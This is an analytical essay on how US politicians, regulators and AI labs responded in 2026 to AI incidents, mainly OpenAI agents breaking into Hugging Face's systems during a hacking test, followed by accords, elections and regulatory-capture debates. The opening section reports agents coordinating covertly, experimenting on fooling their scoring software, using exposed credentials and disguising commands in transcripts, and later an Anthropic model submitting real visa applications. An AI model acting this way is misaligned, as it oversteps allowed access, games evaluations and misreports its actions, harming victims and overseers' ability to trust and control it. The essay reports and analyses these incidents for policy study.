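Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a widely used website where developers share AI models and data. Agents are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI was testing how well these ones could hack, and had meant to keep them cut off from the internet.

According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), more than 1,200 agents that should each have worked alone communicated through an unauthorized message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. They ran experiments for one another on how to fool the software that scored their performance. About 700 of them then joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked rather than to steal the answers. Some also disguised their actions, and about 7 percent of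 the transcripts that investigators evaluated recorded commands that differed from the ones the agent had run. OpenAI later said that the models had also used exposed credentials to get into accounts on four other public services.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and told the public before the end of the month. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published more details in an assessment on 26 August, after two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment, but its assessment did not establish when OpenAI first knew what its agents were doing. It mainly covered 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May.

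The incident meets most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden and unusual, and it suggested that worse could follow. But the direct harm was small and fell on one technology company, and the facts came out over six weeks. This helps explain why eight weeks passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and the first Senate inquiry. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened the inquiry, relied heavily on METR's findings about the number of agents and how they had worked together.

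### Questions from California, Brussels and Congress

Two governments already had laws requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. California officials said that the Hugging Face incident fell below their mandatory reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The state's law requires companies to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI did notify European Union authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation after such a notice.

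Members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI for its internal incident logs by 24 August. The company supplied some of them a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained that OpenAI had hand-picked the outside investigators and supervised their access.

On 9 September Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chaired a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent Altman a six-page letter with 16 questions. He asked for answers and documents by 1 October. Hawley accused OpenAI of letting the tests continue when it knew its agents were misbehaving. He also objected that the outside investigators had no chance to question the internal model behind 95 percent of the attack activity. The next day, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity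 agencies access to safety information about its models. OpenAI replied that it had already investigated the incident thoroughly and published a detailed report.

Hugging Face was only one reason for the timing. That week an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned, saying the labs cared more about beating each other than about safety. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. Both senators made their requests by letter, which a company can answer selectively. Mother Jones called the Senate inquiry a mild concession to public anger and noted that most AI bills had never reached a committee vote. Some of that skepticism is premature, because committees often write letters before they issue subpoenas, but OpenAI's partial answer to the House showed how little a letter could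 achieve.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC, which had stronger tools, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. The investigation had been under way for months by then, according to an earlier news report cited in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). The agency had not said whether it had found any legal violations.

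In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. The demands covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, and the agency reportedly also planned to question top executives (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws the same week.

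A company that ignores such a demand can end up in federal court, so the companies had to provide the information, but they did not have to change how they train or test models. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) notes that FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties. But under the agency's general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, a first violation usually leads to an order, and fines come only if the company breaks it.

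### The White House accord

President Trump called warnings about the dangers of AI a "HOAX" in September, but the incidents continued. Late that month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with several government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Census Bureau. The models had read only public information.

On 29 September Trump hosted the industry's leaders for lunch, and six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for AI. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The accord has four layers:

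- **Technical controls:** The company monitors what its models can do during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and prevents them from hacking other systems.
- **An internal team:** Staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator:** An independent organization makes its own assessment of the controls.
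- **A board committee:** Independent directors receive reports from the internal team and the auditor.

Under the accord, each company picks its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor and no single testing method. House Speaker Mike Johnson described the commitments as voluntary, and Trump called them "morally" binding. The accord also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) in The Western Journal, a partisan outlet that quotes the text at length.

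### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman, in charge. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members. David Sacks, who later accused the labs of seeking regulatory capture, and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

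The Force's charter gives it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on how the government should respond. Counted from the announcement, the deadline is 1 February 2027, though the president can extend the work or move it to an agency. The Force may review how companies report hacks and other incidents, and recommend improvements that use existing legal powers. Officials told the Journal that the Force would leave the industry mainly responsible for managing risk. Clayton had already rejected a pause in a television interview on 30 September and said that consumer protection and product liability laws could deal with AI's harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* noted shortly after the announcement that no document released by then gave the Force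 a role in enforcing the accord.

The Force's first test came within days. Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and the rest in August. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill out a practice form but found the real one when the practice form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

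On 9 October the Force responded that AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm, and called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* reports that the announcement included no penalty or way to check compliance. At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the Force assigned Michael to design a reporting process. It also asked the president's science and technology council to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological risks, and control over models, according to *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) in RedState, another partisan outlet.

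Clayton's public language was tougher than the charter. On 17 October he said that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", and he cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026)). But at a White House meeting on 12 November, the Force urged agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would be more willing to report them, according to a Bloomberg account relayed by Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes the relief differently, as protection for companies whose defenses AI-driven attacks overwhelm. That kind of relief would help victims such as Hugging Face more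 than the labs.

On 3 December, officials met the accord's six signatories, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and set dates for auditors and board reviews. By the end of December, the companies also had to form their internal teams and announce a process for detecting models that enter other systems in unexpected ways. CNA reported that they committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, the target date for the board reviews.

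### What binds the companies

By early December, the federal response had lasted about 20 weeks from Hugging Face's disclosure. Most of its steps relied on the companies' consent.

| Date in 2026 | Federal step | Does it legally bind the labs? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 September | Hawley's letter to OpenAI | No, unless a subpoena follows |
| 29 September | White House accord | No |
| 9 October | The Force's demand for incident reports | It cited no penalty |
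| Mid-October | FTC demands for documents | Yes, but only to supply information |
| 16 October | Federal guidance on handling incidents | No |
| 12 November | Call to limit liability | No; it asks agencies to hold back |
| 3 December | Dates for carrying out the accord | No |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency issued the guidance of 16 October. It lists ten voluntary practices and introduces the term "SI control incident". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the term covers significant actions that nobody instructed an AI agent to take and that compromise its operator's controls. It also covers incidents outside computing, such as unauthorized payments. The Hugging Face break-in, the best-known incident of the year, would almost certainly count, although it was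 too minor to fall under California's binding reporting law.

The accord could still gain some legal force indirectly. A company that advertises independent audits and never has one might face an FTC claim for deceiving customers. On 3 December the Justice Department issued guidance that mentioned the accord's call for strict internal controls and said companies should be ready to explain their AI tools to prosecutors. But the department also said it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). Prosecutors would therefore look at a company's controls mainly after they suspected a crime.

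### Which account fits best

McCubbins and Schwartz's account best explains how officials found out about problems. Hugging Face reported the break-in, Anthropic reported the visa applications, and the June export rule reportedly began with a warning from Amazon. The government did little routine inspection itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart received. It had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

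Relying on complaints works only if somebody notices the harm. The first visa application dates from May, but the State Department learned of the episode from Anthropic in October. In McCubbins and Schwartz's theory, alarms also lead to a remedy, but here most led to more questions. In November a cross-party group of House members founded an AI caucus that plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction, according to Lau and colleagues. The caucus could help Congress react faster, but it doesn't create any new duty for the labs to report.

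Kingdon's streams explain the response better than the other accounts do. The problem was visible, and proposals ranged from outside audits to Sanders's ban. The politics favored the mildest of them, because the president opposed binding rules and could sign an accord without Congress. Sanders's bill lacked the votes to pass, and the president would have vetoed it if it had passed. The companies' own appeals for regulation did not change this, because the president could offer them a voluntary accord instead.

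Birkland's account fits the timing, but the effect of the Hugging Face break-in is hard to measure. Official activity clearly increased after July, but the break-in was only the first of several incidents, and officials were already worried about the hacking skills of models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Nobody can say whether Trump would have signed an accord in September if there had been no further incidents. Downs's cycle fits worst so far because attention came back strongly more than three years after ChatGPT's release, though a long decline could still begin in 2027.

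The small scale of the harm also helps explain why officials used so little compulsion despite all the attention. Nobody died, and the main victim was a company with its own reasons to stay on good terms with AI developers. The labs also held most of the evidence. This created a dilemma, because officials who threaten to punish companies for incidents may hear about fewer of them. The Force's offer of relief in November illustrates this, at least in Bloomberg's account. An inspectorate that could find incidents itself would depend less on the labs, but CAISI was far too small for that.

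### Whether 2026 is too early to judge

Laws often follow disasters by years, so a lack of legislation in December 2026 may be weak evidence about whether laws will eventually pass. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986, after a smaller leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia. The act required companies to report hazardous chemicals and accidental releases to local authorities. In Britain, the Grenfell Tower fire in London killed 72 people in June 2017, but the Building Safety Act became law only in April 2022. It created a regulator that must approve the designs of tall residential buildings before construction starts.

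If binding rules prompted by the Hugging Face break-in took as long as these laws did, they would arrive between the spring of 2028 and the spring of 2031. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, argues that the Congress elected in November could act sooner. He thinks a bill requiring labs to report incidents to Congress might win enough votes from both parties to override a veto, and he suggests attaching AI measures to bills that Congress has to pass anyway. Wiblin is campaigning for such laws and concedes that the evidence on votes is unclear. Meanwhile, Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand safety incident reporting, but her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

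Bhopal and Grenfell are imperfect comparisons because both disasters killed many people, and survivors and bereaved families kept campaigning after the news coverage faded. The Hugging Face incident left no such group, so pressure for a law would have to come from advocacy organizations, voters who fear future harm, or another incident with more victims. A reporting requirement seems more plausible than government approval of new models, since even Clayton was considering one and it would leave the labs free to build and sell what they like.

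## What elected leaders gain and lose by regulating AI companies

The White House accord cost President Trump very little, because it was voluntary. A binding law would cost more. In simplified form, an elected leader will impose one when:

Votes gained + blame avoided > lost growth + donor hostility + party conflict

Votes gained is the number of voters a leader wins over by regulating, minus the number the leader loses. Blame avoided is the anger a leader escapes by acting before an accident. The downsides are damage to jobs, investment and share prices, the money that angry companies give to opponents, and the trouble from defying one's own party. The condition leaves out conviction, which leads some politicians to regulate whatever the political consequences.

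### Why salience matters more than popularity

Salience is how much an issue affects how people vote, as distinct from their opinion of it. A politician can lose votes by passing a popular law if its few opponents care much more about it than its many supporters do.

An elected leader can lose votes by passing a strict AI law that most voters favor. Suppose a million people vote and 70 percent of them favor the law. Most will vote the same way whether or not it passes. But 1 percent of its supporters would switch to the leader because of it, and 4 percent of its opponents would leave, since the opponents include employees, investors and suppliers with more at stake. The leader would gain 7,000 votes and lose 12,000.

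In general, with *N* voters, a share *f* in favor, and *s* and *r* the shares of supporters and opponents who would change their vote:

Net votes = *N* × [*f* × *s* − (1 − *f*) × *r*]

Now suppose the avoided blame is worth 2,000 votes and the losses total 9,000: 4,000 from lost growth, 3,000 from donor hostility and 2,000 from party conflict. All these numbers are invented.

| Share in favor | Supporters who would switch | Opponents who would switch | Net votes | Total gain, with blame avoided | Does the leader act (cost 9,000)? |
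| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 1% | 4% | −5,000 | −3,000 | No |
| 80% | 1% | 4% | 0 | 2,000 | No |
| 90% | 1% | 4% | 5,000 | 7,000 | No |
| 70% | 3% | 4% | 9,000 | 11,000 | Yes |

Raising support by twenty points does not change the decision. Two more supporters in every hundred who care enough to switch do change it.

### What voters said in November 2026

Americans have wanted AI rules for years. In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, found that 80 percent of adults favored rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. Most voters in the 2026 midterms thought AI did more harm than good, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Neither finding measures how many people would change their vote over the issue.

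NBC's exit poll came closer to measuring salience. In *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Nazzaro and Frazin report that 23 percent of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor, for a total of 56 percent. Lau and colleagues, however, describe the same question as covering AI and data centers together. A homeowner worried about electricity bills and a programmer worried about superintelligence could both have answered "crucial", but only the programmer would reward a politician for restricting a lab.

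Voters could also call as many issues important as they liked. In the exit poll published by CBS News (2026), roughly nine in ten said government corruption was a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. When voters had to pick one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. The 56 percent figure is therefore better evidence that AI had become a normal campaign issue than that it decided many votes.

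Other evidence also suggests that the public opposes data centers more than the labs. In an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65 percent opposed having data centers built in their communities, including 52 percent of Republicans. Asked to explain, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility costs. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. The researchers describe the results in *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026).

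Among opponents of data centers, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25 percent for the Republican. The link between opposing data centers and voting Democratic remained after the researchers accounted for partisanship, ideology and demographics. But people who had already decided to vote Democratic may have then adopted the party's position on data centers. Trump's approval rating was 38 percent on election day, so Republicans would probably have lost many of these seats anyway.

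Voters approved 40 of the 41 local and state ballot measures that the researchers counted as limits on data centers. The measures ranged from a 180-day moratorium in Maine to a ban on construction in Ohio, though they also included a Kansas ban on one type of battery storage.

In Ohio's Senate race, Democrat Sherrod Brown attacked Senator Jon Husted for supporting tax breaks for data center developers, and won. Texas governor Greg Abbott promised in 2025 to make the state the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centers. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause existed "in name only", and beat him. It was such a bad year for Republicans that it is hard to know whether an earlier reversal would have kept him in office.

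A politician can win most of these votes by blocking a building permit or making data centers pay more for power, both of which are much easier than deciding which models a lab may release. Bans on data centers could still slow labs down by limiting their computing power, but they would affect careful and reckless labs alike. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, cite the risk of such broad bans as a reason to prepare more precise rules early.

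### Blame for an accident

The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. This gives them a reason not to act as long as nothing has gone badly wrong.

A serious accident would reverse this. Every official who had received a warning and done nothing would have to explain why, and by the end of 2026 many warnings were on record. Altman had talked to White House officials in July about the need to slow AI progress, according to Infobae's *OpenAI estudia frenar sus sistemas de inteligencia artificial más avanzados* (2026). Voluntary agreements are attractive because leaders could cite them after an accident as evidence that they had acted.

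### Campaign money

The AI industry started spending heavily on elections in August 2025, when the political committee Leading the Future launched with commitments of more than $100 million. It opposes strict state AI laws and wants a single, lighter national framework. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

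Leading the Future copied the approach of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's committee, which spent about $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown in 2024. Brown lost his seat but returned to the Senate two years later after campaigning against data centers. Nazzaro and Frazin report that midterm voters rejected industry-backed candidates more generally. Spending seems to have done little to protect the industry once voters were angry about data centers they could see from their homes.

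Industry campaign spending may work better on issues that few voters follow. A politician who sponsors a bill on how labs should test their models gains little from it and may attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising. The super PAC Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first public target. Bores, a New York assemblyman, had sponsored his state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. The campaign against him affected more than his own race, because legislators in other states could see it too.

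Donor hostility is also weaker when the industry is divided. Brockman helped fund a committee that fights state regulation, and a year later he signed a proposal to limit how capable AI may become. These positions are compatible if he wants national rules and no state ones, but a member of Congress could reasonably wonder which position his money would support.

### Growth and the stock market

AI investment was supporting the American economy well before the midterms. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for about 92 percent of US economic growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up about 4 percent of GDP. That probably overstates how much growth the country would have lost without the boom, since some of the money would have gone into other investments and much of the equipment came from abroad. That autumn,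 JPMorgan analysts estimated that AI-related companies had produced about three quarters of the S&P 500 stock index's returns since ChatGPT's release. Millions of Americans hold those companies' shares in their retirement accounts.

Losses on this scale can happen within days. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over a personal scandal. Lau and colleagues recount that Trump lobbied the directors himself, and they reinstated Huang 11 days after he left. A president who intervenes to calm Nvidia's investors has reason to avoid alarming investors in the AI companies that buy its chips.

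Three days after the midterms, Trump promised to work with states that wanted to get rich from AI. He called the systems "GOLD" and said that only foolish leaders would refuse them, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*. Voters in many places had just rejected data centers. Earlier in the year, CBS News had found that more people expected data centers to help local tax revenue than to hurt it, so opponents were not simply unaware of the benefits. Residents have to live with the noise and power lines, while much of the profit goes to shareholders elsewhere.

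The most popular measure, a ban on data centers, directly stops construction. Mandatory testing of a few companies' models would cost the economy far less, but it excites fewer voters. A leader who cared only about growth and votes might offer testing as a substitute for the bans.

### State laws and the preemption fight

State politicians face different incentives because they get local credit for regulating AI labs, while most of the labs' customers and shareholders live elsewhere. A state's rules can still affect the whole country, because a company usually finds it easier to follow one safety procedure everywhere than to write a separate one for each state.

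California is partly an exception, since several of the labs are based there and its budget relies heavily on taxes from technology workers and investors. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and made it easier to sue over catastrophic harm. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Both governors chose disclosure over direct control, even though support for regulation was strong in their states. Illinois legislators took up a similar transparency bill, SB 315. Anthropic backed all three transparency measures, according to The Decoder's *Dario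 Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Preemption, a federal law or action that overrides state laws on the same matter, would remove this option. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in a large budget bill. Many Republican governors and attorneys general objected, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Party conflict worked against the companies because Republicans who distrusted AI regulation also disliked federal interference in their states. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funds from some states. The order could not cancel a state law by itself.

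The midterms strengthened the states most likely to legislate. Democrats won six governorships from Republicans, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. They also gained the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. More state regulation could eventually make Congress more willing to act, since companies facing many different state laws may accept a federal law they would otherwise fight.

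### The FRONTIER Act and the new Congress

From January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft changes to the FRONTIER Act would require labs to disclose, and submit to audits of, their work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. The draft would also override only state AI laws weaker than the federal one, setting a national minimum that California could exceed. This would remove much of what companies and many Republicans wanted from federal legislation, which was a single set of rules, and may be one reason her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte,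 had not signed on.

Democrats' other plans include protection against higher electricity costs, independent safety assessments of advanced AI, and clearer rules on when companies are liable for harm, according to a Reuters report summarized by Hindustan Times. The electricity proposals most directly address voters' complaints. Safety assessments are easier to trade away in negotiations because few people would notice.

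Members of Congress can gain from passing an AI bill even if Trump vetoes it. The political scientist David Mayhew observed in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) that members often benefit just from taking a position. Before the 2028 election, Democrats could use such a bill to make Republicans choose between the president and voters worried about AI. Compromise is also less attractive to Democrats because Trump would share the credit for a modest law he signed.

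Democrats disagree among themselves too. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI, responded to Anthropic's proposal to slow development by saying the country must ban AI too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). A party leader who adopts Anthropic's plan may therefore face criticism from the left for doing too little and from Republicans for doing too much.

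### What the companies asked for

AI labs had asked for regulation before, but in 2026 their requests became more specific and more demanding. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the wise, slow tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest. Anthropic, which had mainly supported transparency rules, now proposed compulsory outside testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. It also wanted a government agency to have the power to block or withdraw dangerous models. Amodei based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they fly.

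On 9 September OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills. He wrote in an essay that the "policy window" was open and that OpenAI intended to use it, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a polemic against OpenAI and another company.

Three days later, Amodei (2026) made a broader demand in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He came to this view because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents might create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside each frontier lab, that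 labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as hoping that slower progress would give safety research "an extra year or two".

Competitors that agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids many agreements to limit output. Amodei therefore suggested that governments grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. This suggestion later gave critics their best evidence for calling the plan a cartel.

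Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, started from the premise that the size of AI's risks depends on what developers and governments choose to do. He proposed five requirements for a federal law, which Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile account, summarizes in detail:

- A lab assesses the risks before it trains a new frontier model or uses one internally, as well as before release.
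- Government agencies, or organizations they license, test the models and can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
- Evaluators from the government or licensed private bodies work inside the labs with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
- For an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, a significantly more capable model cannot help to develop later frontier models, probably with narrow exceptions for safety work.
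- A qualified agency, such as CAISI, sets capability thresholds with matching safety and security requirements, and blocks models that cross a threshold without meeting them.

Under these rules, the government would have much of the authority over releases and some control over research. Amodei still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

He also opposed using federal law to block stronger state laws. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he said a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling". Companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care.

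Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's proposal the same day, writing that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two principles. The first is to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people, with limits that can loosen as safety methods improve. The second is that a lab should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. According to the account of the proposal in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, even a well-behaved system could be too far beyond human understanding for people to control.

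OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of *n* tokens (words or pieces of words), where the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*ᵢ each time:

Perplexity = exp[−(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ]

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. If the probability rises to one in four, perplexity falls to 4, so a lower score is better. The score is hard to dispute when everyone uses the same text and divides it into tokens the same way. But it does not directly measure whether a model can hack a bank or deceive its operators, and OpenAI proposed using it alongside other tests.

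Constantin points out that OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. A legislator could turn most of Amodei's list into a bill, but someone would have to answer those questions before OpenAI's proposal could become one.

### The charge of regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. The government can subsidize them, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or help them fix prices. A favorable rule can greatly benefit a few firms while costing each voter so little that few voters learn about it. Stigler tested this theory on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railroads. The limits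 tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where railroads carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

His theory has the same basis as the example of the million voters. Regulation favors companies when the public is not paying attention, and more attention makes capture harder. After the midterms, Congress would have trouble passing a law that openly served the AI labs. It could more easily pass a strict-looking law with an inconspicuous definition that suits one of them.

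Regulation can serve the public even when industry has captured it. In 1906 Congress expanded federal meat inspection after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted readers. According to economist Patrick Newman, whose account Malone News cites, the large Chicago meatpackers had supported inspection since 1891 because it helped them sell to Europe. They persuaded Congress to keep paying for the inspectors, while smaller competitors also had to meet the federal requirements. This gave the large companies an advantage, but federal inspectors also examined more meat.

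In October 2025, long before Anthropic's 2026 proposals, David Sacks accused the company of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* later argued that compliance costs would strangle new companies, and suggested that open-weight models were the greatest long-term threat to labs such as Anthropic. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes the strategy as one of raising rivals' costs, in which a lab voluntarily accepts a burden and then asks the state to impose it on everyone else.

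Il Foglio compares this to "Bootleggers and Baptists", economist Bruce Yandle's name for alliances between people who want a rule for moral reasons and people who profit from it. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors. Il Foglio argues that Anthropic is both Baptist and bootlegger. That fairly describes its incentives, but a company can profit from a rule and also be right about the danger.

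### The reply from costly delays

Anthropic's best answer is that it has already made some of the sacrifices it recommends. It postponed its next frontier model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company also kept each new frontier model out of research on later models' capabilities for 14 days and moved more than 100 employees from capabilities teams to alignment and security. OpenAI said that its own pause in training and testing in September came "at a real competitive cost".

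Google kept going and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up almost half of it.

Accepting a financial loss is persuasive evidence of a company's good faith only if a company seeking regulatory capture would refuse the loss. Suppose a six-week delay costs a lab $5 billion in later profits, and favorable regulation would bring it $100 billion. A purely selfish lab would accept the delay if it raised the chance of getting that regulation by more than 5 percentage points. An increase that large seems unlikely while a hostile president can veto any bill until January 2029, so accepting the delay is evidence of Anthropic's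 good faith. But the true figures are unknown, and a company worth $2 trillion could afford a long-term bet.

Outsiders also cannot easily verify that the delay was voluntary. A critic quoted by Hot Air suggested that Anthropic had missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. Both companies kept selling new products. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, before announcing that it would hold back further general releases until it got better at detecting misuse. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites similar doubts from the Washington Post about how the promises would affect the companies' behavior.

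### How to tell capture from caution

A bill's details, starting with which companies it covers, are more informative than its supporters' motives. Anthropic's June framework applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations (FLOP) and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A startup below both financial thresholds would be exempt however large its model was.

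A critic quoted by Hot Air alleges that Anthropic's lobbyists circulated sample legislation that set the compute threshold for "frontier models" at 10²⁵, when current ones use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as much. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. If the sample bill kept the money limits, the low compute threshold would matter little. If it dropped them, many smaller developers would have to follow rules that Amodei says he designed for the largest labs, and the accusation of regulatory capture would be much stronger.

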